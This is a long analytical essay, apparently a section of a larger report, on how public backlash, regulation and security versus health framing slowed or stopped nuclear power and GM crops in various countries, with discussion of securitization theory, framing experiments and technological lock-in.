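In the mid-1970s, American shoppers could replace CFC spray cans with pump sprays. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops had much stronger backers, because governments wanted the electricity and companies had invested heavily in both. Public opposition still stopped or slowed them in many rich democracies. Other countries went ahead, and some countries that refused a technology imported its products.

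### Four countries and nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power gave much the same warnings everywhere. They said that a reactor might melt down and spread radioactive material, and that its waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years. Governments responded to these warnings in very different ways.

France had little oil or gas of its own. In 1974, after the oil price shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a programme to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. He did so without public or parliamentary debate, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Thousands of people protested, and one man died at a demonstration in 1977, but the state-owned utility kept building reactors. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

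Italy had four reactors in April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. In a referendum the next year on three technical questions about nuclear power, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each. By 1990 all four reactors had closed. A government elected in 2008 put the cost of that decision at more than €50 billion and planned new reactors. But in 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

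In Germany the anti-nuclear movement began with local opposition to a planned reactor at Wyhl, which was never built, and later produced the Green Party. No utility started building a new reactor after 1982. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the existing reactors in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima, and the last three closed in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half the German reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated gain from avoiding accidents and waste was $0.2 billion a year. By these figures, the harm avoided (H) was far smaller than the benefit forgone (B). Voters evidently feared a rare catastrophe much more than the economists' averages implied. Germany could act on that fear without giving any rival a military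 advantage.

American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, and reactors still supply about 20% of the country's electricity. But opponents could intervene in licensing hearings, the courts and state politics, while French protesters faced a centralised state that had already decided to build reactors. The number of places where opponents could block or delay a project probably mattered as much as the number of people who were worried.

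### From protest to cancelled reactors

In the early 1960s residents north of San Francisco fought a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, and in 1964 the utility abandoned it. Such local campaigns grew into national organisations. In 1971 opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, won a federal court ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to assess each reactor's environmental effects properly. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the ruling affected 88 reactors that were seeking permits, under construction or awaiting a licence.

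The regulators also expanded their rules, going from 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 to 143 in 1978. They often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She blamed the regulators' inability to settle certain issues for this.

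Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest for years before it can sell the plant's electricity. If it borrows at 10% a year and spreads its spending evenly over construction, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes 5 years to build and about 87% to the cost of one that takes 12. Builders needed roughly three to five years for the American plants they finished in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s they usually needed 12 to 17 years for reactors of the same types.

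In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Pielke reports that the typical one of these reactors took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier ones and cost 2.8 times as much, excluding interest.

American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used regulation to price reactors out of the market or whether regulators had no reason to care if reactors were built.

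### Cost and weak demand

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, argue that other forces together mattered more than the accident. Utilities made about 40% of their nuclear plant cancellations before 1979. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3% after the 1973 oil shock, which lengthened the doubling time for demand from ten years to 23. Utilities normally kept 15–20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980.

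This is strong evidence against blaming Three Mile Island alone, but weaker evidence against blaming the backlash as a whole. Opponents had already stopped the planned Bodega Bay plant fifteen years before the accident and won in court eight years before it.

Costs had also started to rise early. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* links the increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated how the cost of a reactor, excluding interest, changed each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled. In every country with early reactors, costs fell and then rose. They began rising first in the United States, in the late 1960s.

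| Country | Cost per doubling, early reactors | Cost per doubling, later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fell 23% | Rose 94% |
| West Germany | Fell 28% | Rose 82% |
| Japan | Fell 35% | Rose 56% |
| France | Fell 34% | Rose 28% |
| South Korea | None built | Fell 33% |

Lang did not study why costs rose. French costs rose even though protesters there mostly failed, so backlash cannot explain the whole increase. One explanation is that each generation of reactors was larger and more complicated than the last. But costs rose much more steeply in the United States and West Germany, where opponents had more success. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which assembled the data Lang used, concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global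 nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that the data left out interest, one of the main costs of delay.

*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This comparison helps separate the effect of opposition from that of general economic conditions, because high wages or expensive loans in those states would have raised the cost of both kinds of plant.

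Some of the extra cost also paid for safety that the first designs lacked. Koomey and Hultman point out that companies began building some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices* says that expensive changes to half-built plants were inevitable given how the industry had chosen to commercialise reactors. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* attributes only some of the overruns to safety rules. AI Impacts therefore goes too far when it attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight.

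Utilities probably stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s mainly because electricity demand was weak. Opposition and changing rules better explain why the reactors they had already started became so expensive. After that experience, investors had little reason to fund new reactors when demand recovered.

Nuclear power also had commercial rivals that gained from the public's fear. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that after Chernobyl, but not before, members of the U.S. Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies cast more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it, though they spoke no more than other members about other safety issues.

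Makarin and colleagues also found that the number of operating reactors grew much more slowly after 1986, and that the slowdown was mostly in democracies. This is poor evidence that Chernobyl stopped construction in the United States. Reactors take years to build and American utilities had ordered none since 1978, so the American fleet would have stopped growing at about that time anyway.

The slowdown did not always make people safer. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that democracies kept older, less safe reactors running longer because new ones were late.

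### The European halt on GM crops

Recombinant DNA hardly troubled the public when companies used it to make insulin, but its use in food did. In 1996 American farmers began large-scale planting of soybeans that could survive a weedkiller and maize that made its own insecticide. These crops saved farmers money or work, but shoppers saw no benefit to offset any risk they perceived.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the first American GM soybeans reached European ports a few months later, mixed with ordinary ones. Officials were vouching for the new crops just after they had lost the public's trust over beef.

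British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. As newspapers and campaigners turned against GM food, the Iceland chain removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most of its larger rivals followed in 1999. Switching cost them little because they could find other suppliers, while keeping the ingredients might have driven customers away. The companies with the most to lose, such as the American seed firm Monsanto, did not sell to shoppers.

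Governments then followed public opinion. A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the European Union needed the member states' approval, and they approved none after October 1998, although no law ever imposed a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing where they came from.

The EU passed those rules in 2003. Companies had to label food made from GM crops even if no altered DNA remained, unless an ingredient contained only accidental traces of up to 0.9%. In May 2004 the EU approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import, ending the halt. Supporters of labels had wanted to give shoppers a choice, but supermarkets expected customers to read the label as a warning and stocked very few products with it. The rules did not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals that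 had eaten GM feed. European farmers therefore went on importing tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it from GM crops in the Americas.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had broken trade rules by causing "undue delay" in its approvals. It also found that six member states had banned particular GM products without properly assessing the risks. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe and did not object to the EU requiring approval before sale.

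The EU had resumed approvals two years earlier, so the ruling changed little. A trade court could tell governments to decide faster, but it could not make supermarkets stock GM food or farmers grow GM crops. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban the cultivation of GM crops on its own territory, and more than half did.

### The Americas

In 2019 farmers planted about 71 million hectares of GM crops in the United States, 53 million in Brazil and 24 million in Argentina. In the entire EU they planted about 0.1 million, nearly all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain.

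American regulators decided in the 1980s to judge a crop by its characteristics rather than by how breeders had made it. Food companies did not have to label GM ingredients, so most American shoppers had eaten them for years before hearing of any controversy. By then, farmers depended on the seeds. The United States had also had no food scandal comparable to BSE.

In Brazil a court blocked GM soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina, planted it anyway and made money. The government, unable to enforce the ban, legalised the harvest in 2003 and passed a permanent law two years later.

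European opinion still affected what Americans planted. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Most GM maize and soybeans become animal feed, oil or industrial ingredients, but people eat wheat as bread and notice what is in it.

Smyth and Pavlovich argue in a 2025 editorial, *Innovation and biotechnology*, that activists are to blame for bans and regulations that keep better crops from hundreds of millions of hungry people, especially in Africa. They do not estimate how many people would have more to eat without the bans, and poverty and war also cause hunger. The evidence is stronger that strict rules favoured large companies. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) report in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that getting a GM crop approved in the EU often costs several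 tens of millions of euros, which only big multinationals can afford. Many opponents of GM crops had objected to these same companies' power over farming.

### Norms, blame and lost learning

AI Impacts compared nuclear power with two other technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but mostly did not. One was geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The other was human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease by chance.

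For decades climate scientists mostly avoided geoengineering because it was taboo. That changed in 2006, when a climate journal published a call for research by the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments remained very rare. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected along with environmental groups. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

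AI Impacts finds this opposition circular because critics say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, then oppose the small experiments that could provide evidence. But many critics also fear that research will make governments less willing to cut emissions, a concern that such experiments could not resolve.

AI Impacts thinks challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran such a trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. In the United States, the ethics boards that review such trials date from a 1974 law. Congress passed it after learning that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades.

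AI Impacts concludes from these cases that social norms, especially when supported by enforceable rules, can hold back even very valuable technologies. A drug company that had infected volunteers without permission would have faced legal penalties, lost its standing among doctors, and perhaps gone out of business. The Brazilian soybean growers faced no comparable disgrace, which helps explain why a court order did not stop them.

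AI Impacts also thinks that regulators have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for the harm caused by a delay. In the case of the estimated 1,100 deaths a year in Germany, nobody can tell which people died because a coal plant ran in place of a reactor, whereas the victims of a meltdown could be identified. European ministers had recently seen the same pressure over BSE, when the public punished officials for their reassurances and would hardly have punished them for being too cautious.

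A third conclusion is that stopping deployment also stops people from learning how to build the technology cheaply and safely, and the high cost then discourages further building. The only two reactors that the United States has started and finished this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, together cost about $35 billion. Pielke attributes the overruns partly to workers' lack of experience after a thirty-year gap, and notes that the second reactor cost less than the first.

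Experience does not always lower costs, however. In the MIT study, American plants based on an existing design cost more than the first of their kind. South Korea, which chose a standard design and kept building it, cut its costs by about half over 25 years. A country probably needs both steady orders and stable designs to lower its costs. In any case, Lang's estimate of the loss is too high. He calculates that American reactors could have cost $349 per kilowatt by 2015 if the early trend had continued. That is less than half the cost of a gas plant, which is a much simpler machine.

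AI Impacts' doubt about who could have collected the benefits applies to nuclear power too. The group estimates that replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save

800 million MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year

as well as up to 20,000 lives. But a utility cannot charge people for cleaner air, so much of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing. The $16 billion also assumes that the utility would otherwise burn coal. Compared with natural gas, AI Impacts finds almost no saving. American utilities that turned down nuclear power in recent decades may have been resisting very little.

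### When backlash fades

In September 2026 Italy's Senate voted 81–51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that about 55% of Italians support new types of reactor, and that support is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made imported gas look dangerous. Italy never stopped using nuclear electricity. It became one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from its neighbours' reactors, so the referendums mostly moved production across the border.

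The new law does not authorise any reactors. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old ones, and local opponents are likely to fight any site the government chooses. The government wants small reactors, which the industry expects to cost €3–6 billion for 300 megawatts, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt, compared with about $15,700 per kilowatt for the Vogtle reactors. Italians may decide that nuclear power costs too much even if they have stopped fearing it.

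Other governments have changed course too. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, and President Trump ordered American regulators to speed up licensing. Technology firms that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of the American revival. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will resist new plants if they bear the risks but get few of the benefits. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025) point out that nuclear power has had similar periods of optimism since the 1950s.

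Restarting an existing reactor is much easier than building one. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island announced that it would reopen the undamaged reactor there, which had closed in 2019. German operators are dismantling their reactors, so a change in public opinion there would come too late to save them. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, nearly three-quarters of those who voted wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

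A new accident can also revive a backlash that seemed to be over, as Fukushima did in Germany and Italy in 2011, although Japan has confirmed only one death from its radiation. Distance from an accident does not reliably predict the reaction. Ukraine, where Chernobyl happened, gets more than half its electricity from reactors, and the Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to the site seem less affected by its memory.

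The EU loosened its rules on plant breeding in June 2026 by adopting a law on gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains that breeders can treat a plant like a conventional one if it has only a few changes of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old GMO rules.

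Negotiations over the EU's NGT regulation had taken more than eight years, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. They have some grounds for complaint, since food from plants in the more lightly regulated category needs no label, and labels had kept GM food off European shelves.

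The EU relaxed its rules mainly by no longer classing many gene-edited plants with older GM crops. Parliament insisted on excluding plants that survive weedkillers or make insecticides from the relaxed rules, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. American farmers began planting crops with those two traits on a large scale in 1996, so the new law leaves the original targets of the backlash under the old restrictions. The new rules will not apply until 2028. Regulators in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines have already approved about ten gene-edited varieties between them.

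## Security threat or health and environmental hazard: what the framing changes

In 1974 French officials saw nuclear reactors as a way to depend less on imported oil, while protesters talked about the same reactors in terms of meltdowns and waste. Social scientists call this framing, which means emphasising aspects of an issue that suggest what the problem is and what people should do about it. A government may build a technology faster if it sees the technology as a matter of national survival, and may limit it if it sees a danger to health. But frames may explain very little, since people will naturally talk about bombs as weapons and spray cans as pollution.

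### Making something a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known theory of security framing in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, and added that people can present almost any issue, including environmental and economic ones, as a matter of survival. They called this securitization.

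Securitization begins when somebody, usually a leader or a senior official, claims that a threat could destroy something valuable, such as the state, a nation's identity or the climate. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. The speaker can then justify measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the loss of civil liberties.

A few years earlier, Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* had compared saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the words changes the situation. An official who calls something a security problem claims a right to use any means necessary against it. Wæver distrusted this power. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had treated much ordinary contact with the West as a threat to their survival and used that as an excuse for repression. West German leaders tried to make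 those governments feel safer, so that they would handle more issues through ordinary politics. Wæver called this move back to ordinary politics desecuritization and thought it was often the better aim.

Critics have found several gaps in the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, points out that Buzan and his co-authors hardly explained who the audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed. There may be more than one audience. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to persuade the public to support invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. Some people in great danger, such as women in Pakistan at risk of honour killings, cannot safely speak. Other scholars think that routine work, such as running a border agency's databases, can turn migration into a security issue without any dramatic speech. Researchers have also mostly studied successful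 attempts, which makes security language look more powerful than it is.

The audience matters a great deal for weapons. A president who wants to fight a war usually has to persuade a legislature, but a secret programme may need the consent of only a few people. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had to convince a handful of officials, none of whom could check what he told them about American laboratories.

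### Treating a danger as a risk

Officials can take a danger seriously without treating it as an enemy. The political scientist Olaf Corry calls this approach riskification in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. He distinguishes a security threat, which causes harm directly and calls for defense, from a risk, which comes from conditions that make harm possible and calls for changing those conditions. The table applies this distinction to two Cold War cases.

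| | Security threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | An enemy's missiles | Chlorine building up in the stratosphere |
| Aim | Deter or defeat the enemy | Keep the chlorine at a safe level |
| Measures | Crash programmes, secrecy | Production limits that governments can tighten |
| Duration | Until the threat ends | Indefinite |

The safety rules for recombinant DNA, which biologists relaxed as evidence came in, also fit the right-hand column. Nobody had to identify an opponent, and nobody looked weak for admitting that an early estimate of the risk had been too high.

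A speaker's language is a poor guide to a government's approach. Politicians often describe climate change as a threat to civilisation, but *Politics for the day after tomorrow* finds that such talk rarely leads to exceptional measures. Governments mostly respond with the piecemeal, technical schemes they use to manage risks. Buzan and his co-authors similarly thought that most environmental threats were too distant to justify emergency action, so attempts to securitize them usually just put the subject on the ordinary political agenda. To find out which frame prevailed, a historian therefore needs to know which officials made the decision and what powers they used.

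### How a security frame can favour building

People who describe a technology as a security threat usually name an adversary, so officials start to ask who will have the technology first as well as how much harm it could do. In the rule H > B + p × L, this draws their attention to p, the probability that a rival builds the technology, and L, the loss if only the rival has it.

When a technology is framed as a security threat, the decision tends to move to defence agencies, whose job is to prepare for the worst an enemy might do. They work in secret, which shuts out people who might catch their mistakes. The U.S. Air Force's overestimate of small Soviet earthquakes, for example, went uncorrected for years. If a rival could also be hiding a programme, finding no trace of one is not very reassuring, and restraint starts to seem as if it leaves the country exposed.

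A government can treat a technology as a security matter and still let people outside the military question it. The 1969 review of American biological weapons went through the National Security Council, but the Joint Chiefs still had to answer questions from diplomats and scientists. Who takes part in the decision may matter more than whether officials call the technology a security matter.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in the journal *Millennium* in 1990, and in a shorter article the next year, that security thinking would damage environmental policy in particular. Several prominent Americans wanted to redefine national security to include environmental threats, and Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental research and monitoring.

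Deudney replied that pollution and war have little in common. Many things, including disease and earthquakes, kill people without threatening national security. Pollution is seldom a problem between nations, since its victims often live in the country that produces it, and it is usually a side effect, whereas people plan wars. The solutions also differ, because armies are secretive and hierarchical and train specialists to kill, while protecting the environment means changing how nearly everyone farms, builds and disposes of waste.

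He admitted that the language of security creates urgency and makes people willing to sacrifice. But he doubted that the urgency would last long enough to change habits, and he thought crash programmes were often bad ones. He gave the example of the American plan to make synthetic fuels, prompted by the energy crisis of the 1970s, and called it a white elephant. He also feared that nationalism would lead people to blame foreigners, which would make international agreements harder to reach. Americans, for example, might care more about deforestation in Brazil than about restoring their own forests.

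Deudney's argument works well for ordinary pollution but less well for technologies that are both dangerous and useful in war. Fallout was a side effect of nuclear tests, but governments ran the tests to improve their weapons. They already had an adversary and worked in secret before anyone framed the tests as a security threat or a health and environmental hazard.

### How a security frame can favour limits

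Calling something a security problem can bring it to the attention of powerful people. The Clinton administration embraced the idea of environmental security that Deudney had criticised. The offices it created included a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council and an environmental security office at the Defense Department, according to the Wilson Center. Yet this attention did not overcome the Senate's opposition to a costly climate treaty in 1997.

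AIDS is the usual example of a health problem that benefited from being framed as a security threat. The UN Security Council discussed AIDS in January 2000, in its first meeting devoted to a health issue. In July the Council passed Resolution 1308, warning that AIDS could threaten stability and security and encouraging countries to offer their peacekeepers voluntary testing and counselling.

The international relations scholar Stefan Elbe has argued both for and against treating AIDS as a security issue. In an article for the French institute Ifri, he wrote that doing so would help bring the international response up to the scale of the epidemic. Soldiers were also at high risk of catching and spreading HIV, so armies could help to slow it. But *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) warned that the same framing could shift the work from civil society to military and intelligence organisations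 with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first, and portraying the disease as an overwhelming threat could undo efforts to reduce stigma. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle whether the benefits outweighed these risks.

Funding for AIDS increased enormously, but it is hard to give the Security Council much credit. In 2003 President George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years, much of it for treatment in Africa, and called his plan "a work of mercy". Treating millions of people had become affordable after an Indian manufacturer offered in 2001 to supply the drugs for about $350 per patient a year, when the usual price in rich countries was over $10,000. Framing AIDS as a security threat may have helped to keep leaders interested, but a humanitarian appeal and cheap drugs could explain most of the spending.

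The harms of the security frame are clearer with other diseases. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, warn that governments may suspend ordinary rights when they treat an infection as a security issue. They consider reserving the label for germs that spread rapidly. The political scientist Jeremy Youde studied official statements about avian flu and concluded that the security frame did more harm than good, because it encouraged governments to use soldiers for medical problems and to put so much into one disease that they neglected others.

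Treaties are the best evidence that security thinking can lead to restraint. Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union later supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons. These limits appealed to security officials because they mostly restricted other countries. The same officials resisted limits that would have taken away something the armed forces valued, such as underground testing.

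The lack of a security framing may have helped the response to ozone loss. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarises a 1995 article by Marc Levy, a political scientist who considered ozone loss one of the two environmental problems that came closest to directly threatening American security. He suggested that the American response worked so well partly because people saw ozone loss as a health problem caused by chemicals. A security alarm would have drawn attention to both the danger and the cost of acting. Levy may be right, but CFCs were also cheap to replace and no country's defence depended on them, so the ozone treaty might have succeeded under either framing.

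### Experiments on climate change

Researchers can separate the effect of a frame from the effect of the problem itself by describing the same problem in several ways to people chosen at random. In December 2010, a team gave each of 1,127 Americans one of three versions of a news article on climate change, about 610 words long. The version about the danger to the environment went to 376 people, the one about national security to 351 and the one about public health to 400. All three also described the benefits of acting. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry.

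The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article produced the least hope and the most anger, though the differences in hope were only marginally significant. The security article particularly angered people who doubted or dismissed climate change, most of whom leaned conservative, although some campaigners had expected it to win conservatives over. One sentence that annoyed them reported that a Pentagon review had called global warming a key issue. They may have felt that somebody was exploiting their concern for national security, or they may not have believed the claim. People who were already alarmed about climate change also reacted most angrily to the security article, but they may have been angry about the danger. The experiment measured feelings about sentences, which are only loosely connected to support for a policy.

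In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry (2022) compared three security frames and found that the one about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect.

A much larger experiment tested a similar frame in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people to rate, from 1 to 7, three European Union proposals to expand renewable energy, improve energy efficiency and set a minimum energy tax. Half of the participants first read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and energy shortages, and the rest first read about floods, droughts and food prices.

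Average support was almost identical with the energy-security introduction (4.79) and the climate introduction (4.76), although Lindahl and colleagues had predicted that the security one would win more support. The difference could easily be due to chance. But compared with the security introduction, the climate one raised support among people who considered climate change the most important recent crisis and lowered it among those who named immigration or the economy.

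A simple calculation shows how such effects can cancel out. About 24% of participants put climate first, and about 41% put immigration or the economy first. Suppose, with invented effects, that the climate introduction raised support by 0.3 points in the first group, lowered it by 0.18 in the second and made no difference to anyone else. The average change would be

0.24 × 0.3 − 0.41 × 0.18 ≈ 0

Among people who read the study's climate introduction, those who put climate first rated the proposals 5.56 on average, and everyone else rated them 4.53. This is the most striking difference in the study, but it is less informative than it looks because both groups read the same introduction. It mostly shows that people who worry about climate change support climate policies more than others do.

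These results suggest that a frame changes who supports a limit more than how many people support it. They are much weaker evidence on whether a frame can start an arms race. The participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, and nobody told them that a rival might build a weapon first. A few officials with secret information and careers at stake decided on the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet germ programme.

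### Does the technology choose the frame?

The main objection to explaining outcomes by framing is that speakers have little choice of frame. Generals would have called the hydrogen bomb a security matter whatever anyone else said, whereas the military had no need for hair spray. If a technology's features determine both the frame and the outcome, the frame does not explain the outcome. Many securitization scholars now partly accept this objection. They think circumstances help determine which security claims sound plausible and who has the standing to make them.

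Technologies that people framed in more than one way offer a test. Within a few weeks, Truman heard his scientific advisers warn that the hydrogen bomb might contaminate the whole world and the Joint Chiefs warn of a Soviet monopoly. He sided with the Joint Chiefs. Since they also believed the bomb had great military value, this case fits the objection well.

Nixon's renunciation of toxin weapons in 1970 shows that a label can influence a decision, although the choice was between two kinds of weapon rather than between a security threat and a hazard. Officials could class toxins with the chemical weapons he had kept or the biological weapons he had given up, and he renounced them most likely because the public thought of them as biological. The label could influence the decision because the military value of toxins was uncertain.

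The United States and the Soviet Union framed recombinant DNA differently, partly because of what each government already wanted. The scientists at Asilomar discussed accidents, while Soviet officials thought about weapons. The Americans could more easily leave weapons out because Nixon had already ended the US offensive biological weapons programme, and Soviet biologists had a reason to raise them because the military had money.

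Frames can also change while a technology stays much the same. Italians rejected nuclear power as a hazard after Chernobyl and Fukushima, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more persuasive to present reactors as protection against dependence on imported gas. Fading memories of Chernobyl probably also helped change opinion.

The response to bird flu research shows that both frames can lead to restraint. In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board worried that terrorists might copy the work and asked journals to leave out the details. It later changed its mind, and the papers were published. In the meantime, flu researchers had begun a voluntary pause that lasted about a year. In 2014, after accidents with other germs at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding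 new experiments of this kind for three years. Officials tried to restrict information when they feared terrorists and stopped funding experiments when they feared accidents. The security frame did not start a race, because making the same virus would not have protected the United States from terrorists.

How a warning is framed may affect what form a limit takes, even when it doesn't determine whether there is one. The 1963 test ban, for example, addressed public concern about fallout but left governments free to test underground. A limit aimed at the arms race would have had to reduce the number of tests, which would have required the armed forces to give up much more.

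These cases suggest that a frame mostly reflects what officials already believe when they are sure that a weapon matters, and has more influence when they are unsure. The evidence is thin because there are only a few cases and none of the governments chose its frame at random.

Even if a framing is at first only a result of other causes, it can affect how a government reacts to later warnings. Anger over the sheep that died in Utah in 1968 helped to end the American biological weapons programme, even though the sheep were killed by nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did involve biological weapons, but it never became a public argument against them, partly because the Soviet programme was a defence secret. The Soviet government also tried to hide civilian accidents, as it did at Chernobyl until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout within days.

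## How early the warning comes and how entrenched the technology is

Companies had been selling CFCs for more than forty years when chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974. Biologists warned about recombinant DNA the same year, only about a year after the first successful experiments. An early warning ought to work better, because few people have invested in the technology or grown used to it, but there is less evidence to support it.

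### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology widely and built other things around it. The same process makes the technology hard to change.

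Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. This meant keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs where nobody could tell in advance what a correction would cost. The drawback is that large units are often cheaper to run if nothing goes wrong.

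He also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct, such as long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power has all of these. Electricity planners could fall into what he called a hedging circle, in which they built for generous forecasts of demand, consumers used the extra electricity, and the forecasts looked right.

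### How a market locks in

People keep a technology partly because they have already paid for it. A company with an old machine compares only that machine's running costs with the full cost of a new one, so it may sensibly keep the worse machine for years. Experience also improves whatever people already use, as it did with aircraft. What others use can matter too, and the economic history article *path dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from sharing a track gauge with the lines they connect to. People who earn their living from a technology also organise to defend it, as CFC producers and their customers did in 1980.

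The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how such advantages accumulate in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In it, two new technologies, A and B, both become more useful as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A while the other half prefer B. The table shows what each buyer gains, using invented numbers.

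| | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer who prefers A** | 10 + number already using A | 7 + number already using B |
| **Buyer who prefers B** | 7 + number already using A | 10 + number already using B |

Buyers follow their own preference at first, and also when they would gain equally from A and B. But once A is four users ahead, even a buyer who prefers B gains more from A, so everyone buys A from then on and its lead keeps growing. On average it takes 16 buyers for one technology to get four users ahead, and B is as likely to do so as A. If the first four buyers all prefer A, nobody ever buys B.

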